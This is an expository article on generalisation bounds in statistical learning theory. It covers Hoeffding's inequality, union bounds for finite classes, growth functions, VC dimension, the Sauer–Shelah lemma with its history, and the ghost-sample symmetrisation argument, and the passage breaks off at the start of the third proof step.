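# Generalisation bounds from VC dimension and parameter-space covers, and the growth-function assumptions behind them

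## Why a bound must hold for every function at once

Statistical learning theory studies mathematically how well a rule fitted to a finite sample will do on new data. Its main results are generalisation bounds, which limit how far a rule's error rate on the sample can differ from its error rate on new cases. Much of the subject builds on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), and the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a set of rules is, is named after them. Most of these bounds depend on how many different rules, or different sets of predictions, there were to choose from. For a neural network that number is hard to determine, and the bound depends heavily on what one assumes about it.

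### True error and training error

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the problem with a visitor to a Pacific island who wants to predict, from colour and softness, whether a papaya will be tasty. The visitor tastes some papayas, records the results and looks for a rule. In general there is an input $x$ (the colour and softness) and a label $y$, which is 0 or 1. Nature produces pairs $(x,y)$ from some fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know, and the training sample consists of $N$ independent draws from it. A classifier is a function $h$ from inputs to labels. It has two error rates:

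$$\mathrm{err}(h)=P[h(x)\neq y],\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)=\frac{\text{number of sample points that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{N}.$$

The quantity on the left is the true error, which is what matters but cannot be computed without knowing the distribution. The quantity on the right is the training error, which can be computed from the sample. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

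A learner picks a function from its hypothesis class $H$, the set of all functions it can output. The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks a function in $H$ with the lowest training error.

ERM can choose a function that has low training error but high true error. Suppose half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike. A function that returns the recorded label for every papaya in the sample and "not tasty" for any other has a training error of 0 but a true error of 1/2.

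All of this, including the bounds derived below, assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy can change dramatically.

### One function, fixed in advance

Take a single function $h$ that somebody wrote down before seeing any data. On each sample point it is either wrong or right, and it is wrong with probability $\mathrm{err}(h)$, independently of the other points. So the training error is just the fraction of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin with bias $\mathrm{err}(h)$. The law of large numbers implies that this fraction approaches the bias as $N$ grows, but it gives no figure for any particular $N$. An inequality from Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities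 for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, does:

$$P\big[\,|\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)|\geq\varepsilon\,\big]\;\leq\;2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the more useful form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ in either direction. For $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ that comes to 0.043. The distribution does not appear in the formula, and neither does anything about $h$, which could be a line or a billion-parameter network. (The inequality is also hard to beat in this generality. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, Hoeffding's results stood unimproved until 1995, when Talagrand inserted some missing factors.)

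### What goes wrong when the data do the choosing

A learning algorithm chooses its function after seeing the data. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, uses coin tosses to show why this is a problem. One fair coin tossed 10 times has about a 0.1% chance of giving 10 heads. With 1,000 fair coins, each tossed 10 times, the chance that at least one gives 10 heads is $1-(1-2^{-10})^{1000}$, about 62% (Abu-Mostafa's slide has 63%).

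Now suppose that each of 1,000 classifiers ignores its input and answers by tossing a fair coin, so each has a true error of exactly 1/2. ERM picks the classifier that scores best on a sample of 10 points. That classifier gets all 10 right with probability 62% and at least 9 right with probability above 99.99%, but its true error is still 1/2.

The chance that the winner has a gap of 1/2 on 10 points is at least 62%, but applying Hoeffding's inequality to the winner would give an upper bound of $2e^{-5}$, or 1.3%. The inequality does hold for any one of the 1,000 classifiers named in advance, for which the chance of so large a gap is only 0.2%. It does not apply to the winner because it requires the $N$ individual errors to be independent. As *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) points out, the errors of the ERM output are not independent, because the choice of function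 depended on all the sample points together.

More data does not necessarily help if the class is large enough. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample is $n$ of them, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. Some function in the class always fits the sample perfectly. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the function's predictions for them are no better than chance, so its expected true error is at least 1/4 however large $n$ is.

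An easy practical way to avoid this problem is to hold some data back. If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out points, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly on those points. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter from a Princeton text on deep learning, acknowledges that experimenters therefore don't need generalisation theory to estimate the gap. It describes the theory's purpose as explaining how the choice of architecture, algorithm and training data leads to a small gap. Held-out data also stop being a clean test once someone uses them to choose among candidates, and the coin problem returns. Current work still has to account for this. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) includes the single-function rule in experiments that use the same data for fitting and scoring, but only as a diagnostic for comparison, with a separate check of how often the rule holds.

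### Uniform convergence

The coin example suggests making the gap small for all 1,000 classifiers at once. It would then be small for the winner too, however the winner was chosen. Vapnik and Chervonenkis set up the problem by noting that Bernoulli's theorem covers the frequency of one event, while many applications need to estimate the probabilities of a whole class of events from the same sample.

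A class $H$ has the uniform convergence property if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size beyond which, whatever the distribution,

$$P\big[\,|\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)|\leq\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } h\in H\,\big]\;\geq\;1-\delta.$$

A uniform bound differs from Hoeffding's inequality in that "for every $h$" is inside the probability. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee.

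It is a strong demand and some quite natural classes fail it. One of the examples in Vapnik and Chervonenkis is the class of all open subsets of the interval $[0,1]$. Draw any number of points uniformly from the interval and put a minute open interval around each. The union of these is an open set that contains the entire sample, so its frequency is 1, while its probability is as close to 0 as one likes. The largest gap over the class is therefore 1 for every sample of every size. (This is the memorising papaya-taster again, in different clothes.)

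### The bound for a finite class

For a class with finitely many functions, uniform convergence follows from Hoeffding's inequality and one elementary fact, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let the bad event for $h$ be that its gap is $\varepsilon$ or more. Each bad event has probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$, and there are $|H|$ of them, so

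$$P\big[\text{some } h\in H \text{ has a gap of at least } \varepsilon\big]\;\leq\;2|H|e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set this equal to $\delta$ and solve. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in $H$ satisfies

$$|\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The number of functions affects the bound only through its logarithm. With $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.043 for one function, 0.073 for a thousand and 0.094 for a million. The course chapter *Generalization* gives an example in which someone initialises 100 networks at random and, without training any, keeps the one that best fits the data. On 1,000 samples, the gap for that network is at most 0.064 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many weights it has.

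For the 1,000 coin-flippers on 10 points the bound is 0.73, so it allows a gap of 1/2. Getting every gap below 0.1 takes 530 points. In Seldin's birthday example $\ln|H|$ is $2n\ln 2$, which grows in proportion to the sample, so the bound stays above 0.8 however large the sample is. The bound is therefore only informative when $\ln|H|$ is much smaller than $N$.

The union bound is not very loose for the coin-flippers, because they err independently of one another. Adding up their exact chances of a perfect score gives $1000/1024\approx 0.98$, while the true chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is 0.62. When two functions agree on almost every input, however, their bad events nearly coincide, and the union bound counts them twice.

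### What this implies for the minimiser of training error

Suppose every gap in the class is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat h$ be a function with the lowest training error and $h^*$ one with the lowest true error. Then

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat h)\;\leq\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(\hat h)+\varepsilon\;\leq\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h^*)+\varepsilon\;\leq\;\mathrm{err}(h^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps hold because $\hat h$ and $h^*$ each have a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, and the middle step holds because no function in the class has a lower training error than $\hat h$. So ERM comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best function in the class, which is within 0.15 for 1,000 functions and 1,000 samples.

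The best available function may still be a poor one. The best of the coin-flippers has a true error of 1/2, so a function that comes close to it is only about as good as guessing. Enlarging the class may add a better function, but it also raises $\ln|H|$ and therefore the number of samples needed to find that function.

Sterkenburg cautions that the probability $1-\delta$ refers to the drawing of the sample, before anyone has seen it. Once the sample has been drawn and a particular function has a low training error, it does not follow without further argument that *this* function probably has a low true error. Like most of the field, Sterkenburg still accepts such guarantees as a justification for ERM.

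### A faster rate when a perfect function exists

The bound improves a great deal in the realisable case, where some function in $H$ has zero true error. That function makes no mistakes on the sample, so ERM always returns a function with zero training error, and the only danger is that a bad function also happened to get every point right. A function with true error above $\varepsilon$ does this with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N\leq e^{-\varepsilon N}$. By the union bound, the chance that any such function in the class does it is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with zero training error satisfies

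$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The table gives the bounds for $\delta=0.05$.

| $N$ | One fixed function | 1,000 functions, general case | 1,000 functions, realisable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.00099 |

Ten times the data cuts the realisable bound by a factor of ten but the general bound only by a factor of about three. Below 19 samples the realisable bound is the looser of the two, though neither is very useful there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the difference to what each proof must establish. The general bound requires estimating every function's error from both sides, and these estimates are noisy. With 1,000 samples, the training error of a function with true error 0.50 has a standard deviation of 0.016, which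 is too large to tell it from a function with true error 0.51. The realisable bound only requires ruling out a perfect training score that arises by chance, and a function that is wrong 1% of the time gets all 1,000 samples right with a probability of about 0.00004.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) credits the realisable bound to Valiant (1984) and extends it to an infinite class that is a union of finite pieces $H_1,H_2,\dots$. The extension gives each piece $H_\ell$ a share of the failure probability $\delta$ proportional to $1/\ell^2$, with the shares adding up to $\delta$. A function from $H_\ell$ then obeys the bound with $\ln|H_\ell|$ in place of $\ln|H|$ and an extra $\ln(\pi^2\ell^2/6)$ in the numerator. This argument works for any infinite class whose members can be put in a list.

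### Networks with real-valued weights

A neural network has $W$ real-valued weights, and every setting of the weights gives a function. There are uncountably many settings, and in general they give uncountably many functions. $\ln|H|$ is then infinite and the bound is vacuous.

One reply is that computers do not store real numbers. If each of $W$ weights takes up 64 bits, there are at most $2^{64W}$ settings, and *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that $(128W+2\ln(2/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for ERM to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best function in the class. This is valid, but the sample sizes are discouragingly large. Sutherland takes a 100-megabyte network, which is small by current standards. It has 800 million bits, so $\ln|H|$ is about 554 million. To guarantee that ERM comes within 0.2 of the best such network, with a confidence of only one half, the bound requires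 about 28 billion samples.

The answer also depends on the number format, which should have very little to do with learning. At $b$ bits per weight, the general bound can drop below 1, and so stop being vacuous, only when $N$ exceeds about $0.35\,bW$. That is about 22 samples per weight at 64 bits and about 3 at 8 bits, though rounding the weights to 8 bits may hardly change what the network does. Sutherland notes that the union bound treats a network and its copy with one weight shifted by 0.00001 as unrelated functions, although their errors are almost the same.

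The bound must replace $|H|$ with a count that ignores such differences. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the distinct labellings that the class can produce on a set of sample points (the growth function). Another method lays a finite grid, or cover, over the space of weights and applies the union bound only to the grid points. There are at most $2^N$ labellings of $N$ points, so the growth function is finite even for a network with real weights. But the bound shrinks as $N$ grows only if the logarithm of the count grows more slowly than $N$, and $\ln 2^N$ is proportional to $N$, as in the birthday example.

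## Counting distinct predictions: the growth function and the Sauer–Shelah lemma

Two functions that agree on every sample point make the same mistakes on the sample, even if they differ elsewhere. So for given true labels, a class has as many patterns of mistakes on the sample as it has labellings of it. Kandasamy, Kiefel and Salzer (2023), in *PAC bound in a finite VC class, Proof of Sauer's lemma*, illustrate this with thresholds on a line, where each function outputs 0 below some value and 1 from that value upwards. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on the points −1 and 1 they produce only the labellings 00, 01 and 11. If the true labels are 0 and 1, then 00 is wrong on the second point, 01 is right on both, and 11 is wrong on the first.

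### The growth function, shattering and VCdim

Each function $h$ in a class $H$ turns $N$ points into a string of $N$ labels. The growth function is the largest number of different strings that $H$ can produce on any choice of $N$ points:

$$\Pi(N)=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\big|\{(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_N)) : h\in H\}\big|.$$

Vapnik and Chervonenkis named the growth function. It is a function of $N$, and because it is a maximum over all samples of size $N$, it doesn't depend on the particular sample or the distribution. It never exceeds $2^N$ or $|H|$.

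A class $H$ shatters a particular set of $k$ points if it produces all $2^k$ labellings of them. It then also shatters every subset of that set, including the empty set, whose only labelling is the empty one.

VCdim is the size of the largest set that $H$ shatters, or infinity if $H$ shatters sets of unlimited size. It is also the largest $N$ for which $\Pi(N)=2^N$. Proving that VCdim is at least $k$ requires only one shattered set of $k$ points, but proving that it is less than $k$ requires showing that $H$ shatters no set of $k$ points.

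A class can have VC dimension 3 without shattering every set of three points. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) gives the example of functions that equal 1 inside some disc in the plane and 0 outside it. This class shatters the corners of an equilateral triangle, so $\Pi(3) = 8$. It shatters no set of four points, so its VCdim is 3. Neither value is affected by the class's failure to shatter three points on a line, where any disc that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

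### Exact counts on a line

A threshold labels $N$ ordered points with a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. The change can come in $N+1$ places, so $\Pi(N)=N+1$. One point can receive both possible labellings, but two points can receive only 3 of the 4, because 10 is impossible. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

Now let each function answer 1 inside some interval and 0 outside. The points with label 1 form an unbroken run. There are $N(N+1)/2$ ways to choose the first and last point of the run, and one further labelling has no 1s at all, so

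$$\Pi(N)=\frac{N(N+1)}{2}+1.$$

The first three values are 2, 4 and 7. The missing labelling of three points is 101, and VCdim is 2.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has a weight vector $w$ in $n$ dimensions and answers 1 or 0 according to the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. Consider $N$ points in general position, which means that any $n$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, and count only the labellings for which no point lies on the boundary. The number of these is

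$$L(N,n)=2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

The formula is usually called Cover's function counting theorem, after a 1965 article, but Cover (1964) had already stated and proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. Cover and Efron (1967) explain in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* that Schläfli proved it in the nineteenth century as a theorem about how many regions a set of hyperplanes cuts space into, and that Steiner had solved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826. Counting these regions is the same problem as counting labellings, because each data point $x$ cuts the space of weight vectors along the hyperplane $w\cdot x=0$, and two weight vectors label all the points alike exactly when they lie in the same region.

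Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Suppose there are $N$ points and a new point $x$ arrives. Every old labelling extends to at least one labelling of all $N+1$ points. It extends to two if some hyperplane that produces it passes through $x$, because a tiny tilt then puts $x$ on either side without disturbing the others. (Conversely, if $w_1$ and $w_0$ produce the same old labelling but disagree about $x$, some weighted average of them is a hyperplane through $x$ that still produces it.) A hyperplane forced to pass through $x$ has lost one degree of freedom, so the number of old labellings that extend twice is the count for $N$ points in $n-1$ dimensions. Hence

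$$L(N+1,n)=L(N,n)+L(N,n-1),$$

and with $L(1,n)=2$ for $n\geq1$ and $L(N,0)=0$ the formula follows from Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients. For points in special position the equals sign becomes "at most", so $L(N,n)$ is the growth function.

The same formula covers lines that need not pass through the origin if each point gets a third coordinate equal to 1. Then $n=3$ and the count is $N^2-N+2$. Three points not on one line have all 8 labellings. Four points have 14 of 16, and for the corners of a square, the two missing labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. In general, the formula gives $2^N$ for $N\leq n$ and $2^{n+1}-2$ for $N=n+1$, so VCdim equals $n$, the number of weights.

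When the number of points exceeds the VCdim, a classifier can no longer produce every labelling of them, but it may still produce most. At $N=2n$ the formula gives half of all $2^N$ labellings. A linear classifier with 100 weights has a VCdim of 100, but it can produce more than 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points in general position, half of those of 200 points and under 0.1% of those of 250. Cover proved that the drop around $N=2n$ becomes perfectly sharp as $n$ grows, and proposed two patterns per weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

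The same count works for curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their parameters. A conic section in the plane, for instance, has six coefficients, so it behaves like a hyperplane in six dimensions. Kakade, in *Growth Functions and the VC dimension*, proves a general bound: if the classifiers answer 1 where $g(x)>0$, for $g$ in a $k$-dimensional vector space of functions, then VCdim is at most $k$. For any $k+1$ points, the possible vectors of values $(g(x_1),\dots,g(x_{k+1}))$ fill a space of at most $k$ dimensions, so some nonzero vector $\lambda$ is perpendicular to all of them, and its sign can be chosen so that it has a positive entry. If some $g$ gave label 1 where $\lambda_i>0$ and label 0 everywhere else, every term of $\sum\lambda_i g(x_i)$ would be zero or more and at least one would be positive. But the sum has to be 0, so the class cannot produce that labelling.

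### One parameter and infinite VCdim

That proof relies on linearity, and without it the VCdim can differ from the number of parameters. Convex polygons with $k$ vertices have $2k$ coordinates but, according to a table in Kakade, a VCdim of $2k+1$. Sine waves have finitely many parameters but infinite VCdim.

Let the classifier with frequency $\omega$ answer 1 where $\sin(\omega x)>0$ and 0 elsewhere. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* has a construction that shatters the points $x_j=2\pi/10^j$ for $j=1,\dots,N$, however large $N$ is. Given any desired labels, set

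$$2\omega = 1+\sum_{j\,:\,x_j\text{ should get }0}10^j .$$

The digits of $2\omega$ are all 0s and 1s, and they record the labels. For the labels 0, 1, 0 on three points, $2\omega=1+10+1000=1011$, and the values of $\omega x_j$ are $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$. If the fractional part of a multiple of $\pi$ is not zero, its sine is negative when the whole part is odd and positive when it is even. Here the whole parts are 101, 10 and 1, so the classifier outputs 0, 1, 0. This works in general because dividing by $10^j$ moves the digit for $x_j$ into the units place and the final 1 of $2\omega$ past the decimal point, so the fractional part is never zero.

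So a class with one real parameter has $\Pi(N)=2^N$ for every $N$. This construction requires unlimited precision, since $\omega$ needs about one more decimal digit for each extra point. A class that shatters $N$ points must contain at least $2^N$ functions, so sine classifiers with a 64-bit $\omega$ have a VC dimension of at most 64.

The points don't have to be special, because the class shatters almost every sample. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan, in *sin(ωx) Can Approximate Almost Every Finite Set of Samples*, proved that for points drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ there is, with probability 1, a sine wave passing as close as one likes to any chosen heights strictly between −1 and 1. The exceptions to their theorem are points that satisfy a linear relation with rational coefficients, and on some of those the class cannot produce every labelling. For example, no sine wave gives $x$, $2x$,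 $3x$ and $4x$ the labels 1, 1, 0, 1. If $\theta$ is $\omega x$ up to multiples of $2\pi$, the first two labels require $0<\theta<\pi/2$ and the third requires $\theta\geq\pi/3$. Then $4\theta$ is at least $4\pi/3$ and less than $2\pi$, where the sine is negative, so the fourth label must be 0.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

A finite VCdim limits the growth function at every $N$. If VCdim is $d$, then

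$$\Pi(N)\;\leq\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N}{i}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of ways to choose at most $d$ of the $N$ points. A short proof uses a slightly stronger statement, which Sutherland credits to Pajor: *any non-empty family $F$ of labellings of a finite set $S$ shatters at least $|F|$ subsets of $S$*, counting the empty set.

The proof is by induction on the size of the family. A family with one labelling shatters the empty set, so it shatters at least one set, as required. If $F$ has two or more labellings, two of them differ at some point $x$. Let $F_1$ be the family of labellings in $F$ that give $x$ the label 1, and $F_0$ the family of those that give it 0. Both are non-empty and smaller than $F$, so by the induction hypothesis $F_1$ shatters at least $|F_1|$ sets and $F_0$ at least $|F_0|$. $F$ shatters all of these sets too, and none of them contains $x$, because $x$ has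 the same label throughout $F_1$ and the same label throughout $F_0$.

A set $T$ on both lists counts only once towards the total for $F$, but $F$ also shatters $T\cup\{x\}$, because $F_1$ supplies every labelling of $T$ together with a 1 at $x$, and $F_0$ supplies every labelling of $T$ together with a 0. The set $T\cup\{x\}$ is on neither list, since it contains $x$, and different sets $T$ give different sets $T\cup\{x\}$. Each set on both lists therefore adds one new set to the total, so $F$ shatters at least $|F_1|+|F_0|=|F|$ sets.

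The Sauer–Shelah lemma follows. Let $F$ be the set of labellings that $H$ produces on some $N$ points. $F$ shatters at least $|F|$ subsets of these points, but none with more than $d$ points. There are $\sum_{i\leq d}\binom{N}{i}$ subsets with at most $d$ points, so $|F|$ is at most this sum.

Intervals on three points make a good check by hand. The family has seven labellings, all except 101. Split it at the middle point:

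- $F_1$ consists of 010, 110, 011 and 111. It shatters the empty set, $\{1\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$.
- $F_0$ consists of 000, 100 and 001. It shatters the empty set, $\{1\}$ and $\{3\}$, but not $\{1,3\}$, for which it would need 101.

The empty set, $\{1\}$ and $\{3\}$ are on both lists. Adding the middle point to each gives $\{2\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, which the whole family also shatters. With the four sets from the first list, that makes seven shattered sets for seven labellings. The lemma with $d=2$ also gives $1+3+3=7$.

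The Sauer–Shelah lemma's bound is often loose. For example, thresholds that may face either way (0s then 1s, or 1s then 0s) have VC dimension 2 and produce $2N$ labellings of $N$ distinct points. On four points they produce 8 labellings, while the lemma's bound is $1+4+6=11$.

This bound is the best possible in terms of $N$ and $d$ alone, because some classes reach it. One is the class of all functions on an infinite domain that answer 1 on at most $d$ points. It shatters every set of $d$ points but no set of $d+1$ points, since none of its functions answers 1 on $d+1$ points. On any $N$ points it produces exactly the labellings with at most $d$ 1s, of which there are $\sum_{i\leq d}\binom{N}{i}$. Some geometric classes also reach the bound. An example in Vapnik and Chervonenkis is the class of half-spaces $w\cdot x\geq1$ in $n$ dimensions, none of which contains the origin. Its VCdim is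 $n$ and its growth function is exactly $\sum_{i\leq n}\binom{N}{i}$.

For linear classifiers with $n$ weights, the lemma's bound exceeds Cover's exact count by $\binom{N-1}{n}$. For lines in the plane and 10 points, the bound is 176 labellings and the exact count is 92. As $N$ increases, Cover's count grows like $N^{n-1}$ and the lemma's bound like $N^n$. The exponent of the growth function can therefore be smaller than VCdim, which is only an upper bound on it.

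### Who proved it

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. The announcement stated the lemma without proof, most likely because of a three-page limit, according to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013). The full paper reached its editors in May 1969 and came out in 1971.

Its bound is weaker than the one above. There, $n$ is the smallest sample size at which $\Pi(n)<2^n$, which is $d+1$ in the notation used here, and the bound is $\Pi(N)<\sum_{i\leq d+1}\binom{N}{i}$. For thresholds and 100 points that sum is 5,051, while the sum up to $d$ gives the true value of 101. Sauer proved the sharper version in 1972. Bottou compares the two in *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* and finds that the difference matters little for learning theory. Both proofs add points one at a time, much like the derivation of Cover's count.

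Shelah needed the lemma for mathematical logic. In *A Combinatorial Problem* (1972), he states it without proof, credits it to Perles and himself, and adds that Sauer proved it "later and independently". Sauer told Bottou that Erdős had brought the question on a visit to Calgary, and that the proof took a few weeks at most. Sauer had also heard that Perles proved the lemma at Shelah's request, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again. Bottou suspects that Erdős's question goes back to the 1968 announcement, which is plausible but not established.

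### Where the e comes from

A sum of binomial coefficients is awkward to work with, so most authors replace it by a simpler upper bound. For $N\geq d\geq1$,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N}{i}\;\leq\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N}{i}\Big(\frac{N}{d}\Big)^{d-i}\;\leq\;\Big(\frac{N}{d}\Big)^{d}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\Big(\frac{d}{N}\Big)^{i}\;=\;\Big(\frac{N}{d}\Big)^{d}\Big(1+\frac{d}{N}\Big)^{N}\;\leq\;\Big(\frac{eN}{d}\Big)^{d}.$$

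The first step multiplies each term by a power of $N/d$, which is at least 1. The second factors out $(N/d)^d$ and extends the sum from $d$ to $N$, which only adds positive terms. The binomial theorem then gives the closed form. The last step uses the inequality $1+x\leq e^x$ with $x=d/N$.

The $e$ in the bound $(eN/d)^d$ cannot be dropped. The term $\binom{N}{d}$ alone is at least $(N/d)^d$, and the other terms of the sum are positive, so the inequality without the $e$ is false. At $N=d$, for example, the sum is $2^d$ while $(N/d)^d$ is 1. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, the last term of the sum dominates and is close to $N^d/d!$. By Stirling's formula $d!$ is about $\sqrt{2\pi d}\,(d/e)^d$, so the sum is about $(eN/d)^d/\sqrt{2\pi d}$, and the simpler bound is too large by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2\pi d}$.

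The table compares the exact count for lines in the plane, which have a VCdim of 3, with the two bounds for $d=3$.

| $N$ | All labellings, $2^N$ | Lines in the plane | Sauer–Shelah bound | $(eN/3)^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 26 | 93 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 | 744 |
| 100 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 9,902 | 166,751 | 743,909 |
| 1,000 | $1.1\times10^{301}$ | 999,002 | $1.7\times10^{8}$ | $7.4\times10^{8}$ |

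### Exponential or polynomial, and nothing between

By the lemma, either a class has infinite VCdim and $\Pi(N)=2^N$ for every $N$, or it has finite VCdim $d$ and $\Pi(N)$ is bounded by a polynomial in $N$ of degree $d$. So no class has a growth function like $2^{\sqrt N}$ or $1.9^N$.

This is surprising because the polynomial case requires so little. Suppose only that a class misses at least one of the 16 labellings on every set of four points. It might still produce 15 of them, or 94%, on every such set. Yet it can produce at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of any ten points, or 17%, and on a hundred points the proportion it can produce is below $10^{-24}$.

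In the polynomial case $\ln\Pi(N)$ is at most $d\ln(eN/d)$, which grows much more slowly than $N$. A union bound over labellings requires this slower growth if it is to shrink as the sample grows, though turning the count into an error bound takes a further argument. In the exponential case, uniform convergence can still hold for a particular distribution, because $\Pi(N)$ is a maximum over all point sets and the distribution may never produce the sets with the most labellings. For example, if the inputs take only 20 different values, any class, including the sine waves, gives a sample of any length at most $2^{20}$ labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, for a given distribution, uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings of a random sample, divided by $N$, tends to 0.

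The polynomial bound can also require many samples before it becomes useful. At $N=2d$ the Sauer–Shelah sum is still more than half of $2^N$, and $(eN/d)^d$ drops below $2^N$ only when $N$ exceeds about $3.05d$. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, $(eN/d)^d$ therefore improves on $2^N$ only after about three million samples.

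## From the count to an error bound: the ghost-sample argument

For a finite class, the union bound gave a failure probability of at most $2|H|e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. We cannot simply replace $|H|$ with $\Pi(N)$, the maximum number of labellings the class can produce on $N$ points, because the gap between training error and true error also depends on a function's labels outside the sample. Suppose every papaya is tasty and no two are alike. One function answers "tasty" for all papayas, and another answers "tasty" only for the $N$ papayas in the sample. Both have a training error of 0, but the first has a true error of 0 and the second has a true error of 1.

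Choosing one representative function for each labelling doesn't help, because the choice depends on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality requires a function fixed in advance.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by comparing the training error with the error on a second sample, rather than with the true error, so that only $2N$ points matter. The second sample is usually called the ghost sample, because nobody collects it, and the technique is called symmetrisation. The proof has three steps.

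### Step one: bring in a second sample

Let $S$ be the training sample and let $S'$ be another $N$ independent draws from the same distribution. Write $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}'(h)$ for the error rate of $h$ on $S'$. If $N\geq 2/\varepsilon^2$, then

$$P\big[\text{some } h \text{ has } |\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)|>\varepsilon\big]\;\leq\;2\,P\big[\text{some } h \text{ has } |\widehat{\mathrm{err}}'(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)|\geq\varepsilon/2\big].$$

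To see why, suppose that some function has a gap above $\varepsilon$ on $S$, and pick one such function $h_0$. The choice depends on $S$ but not on $S'$, so we can treat $h_0$ as fixed when $S'$ is drawn. Its error rate on $S'$ is an average of $N$ independent 0–1 variables, so its variance is at most $1/(4N)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average differs from $\mathrm{err}(h_0)$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $1/(N\varepsilon^2)$, which is at most 1/2. So with probability at least 1/2, $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}'(h_0)$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true error, and therefore at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from the training error.

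This introduces a factor of 2 in the probability and replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/2$. The factor of 2 has little effect on the bound and is larger than necessary. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $N=200$, the smallest sample allowed, the ghost sample is close enough about 85% of the time even when the variance is as large as possible. Halving $\varepsilon$ weakens the bound much more, because the exponent contains $\varepsilon^2$.

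### Step two: swap points at random

We pair each point of $S$ with the point in the same position in $S'$. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two points, along with their true labels, if it lands heads. All $2N$ points are independent draws from one distribution, so the swapped samples have the same distribution as the original ones. We can therefore hold the $2N$ points fixed and treat only the coins as random.

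Take one function $h$. In each pair, subtract its mistake on the training point (1 if wrong, 0 if right) from its mistake on the ghost point. The result $a_i$ is −1, 0 or 1, and a swap reverses its sign. After the swaps, the difference between the two error rates is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i a_i,$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is an average of independent terms between −1 and 1 with mean zero. For such averages, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a value at least $t$ away from zero by $2e^{-Nt^2/2}$. With $t=\varepsilon/2$ that is $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$.

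Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all $(2N)!$ orderings of the points instead of swapping pairs. They got the same exponent but omitted the derivation, calling it "simple but long".

### Step three: take the union bound over labellings

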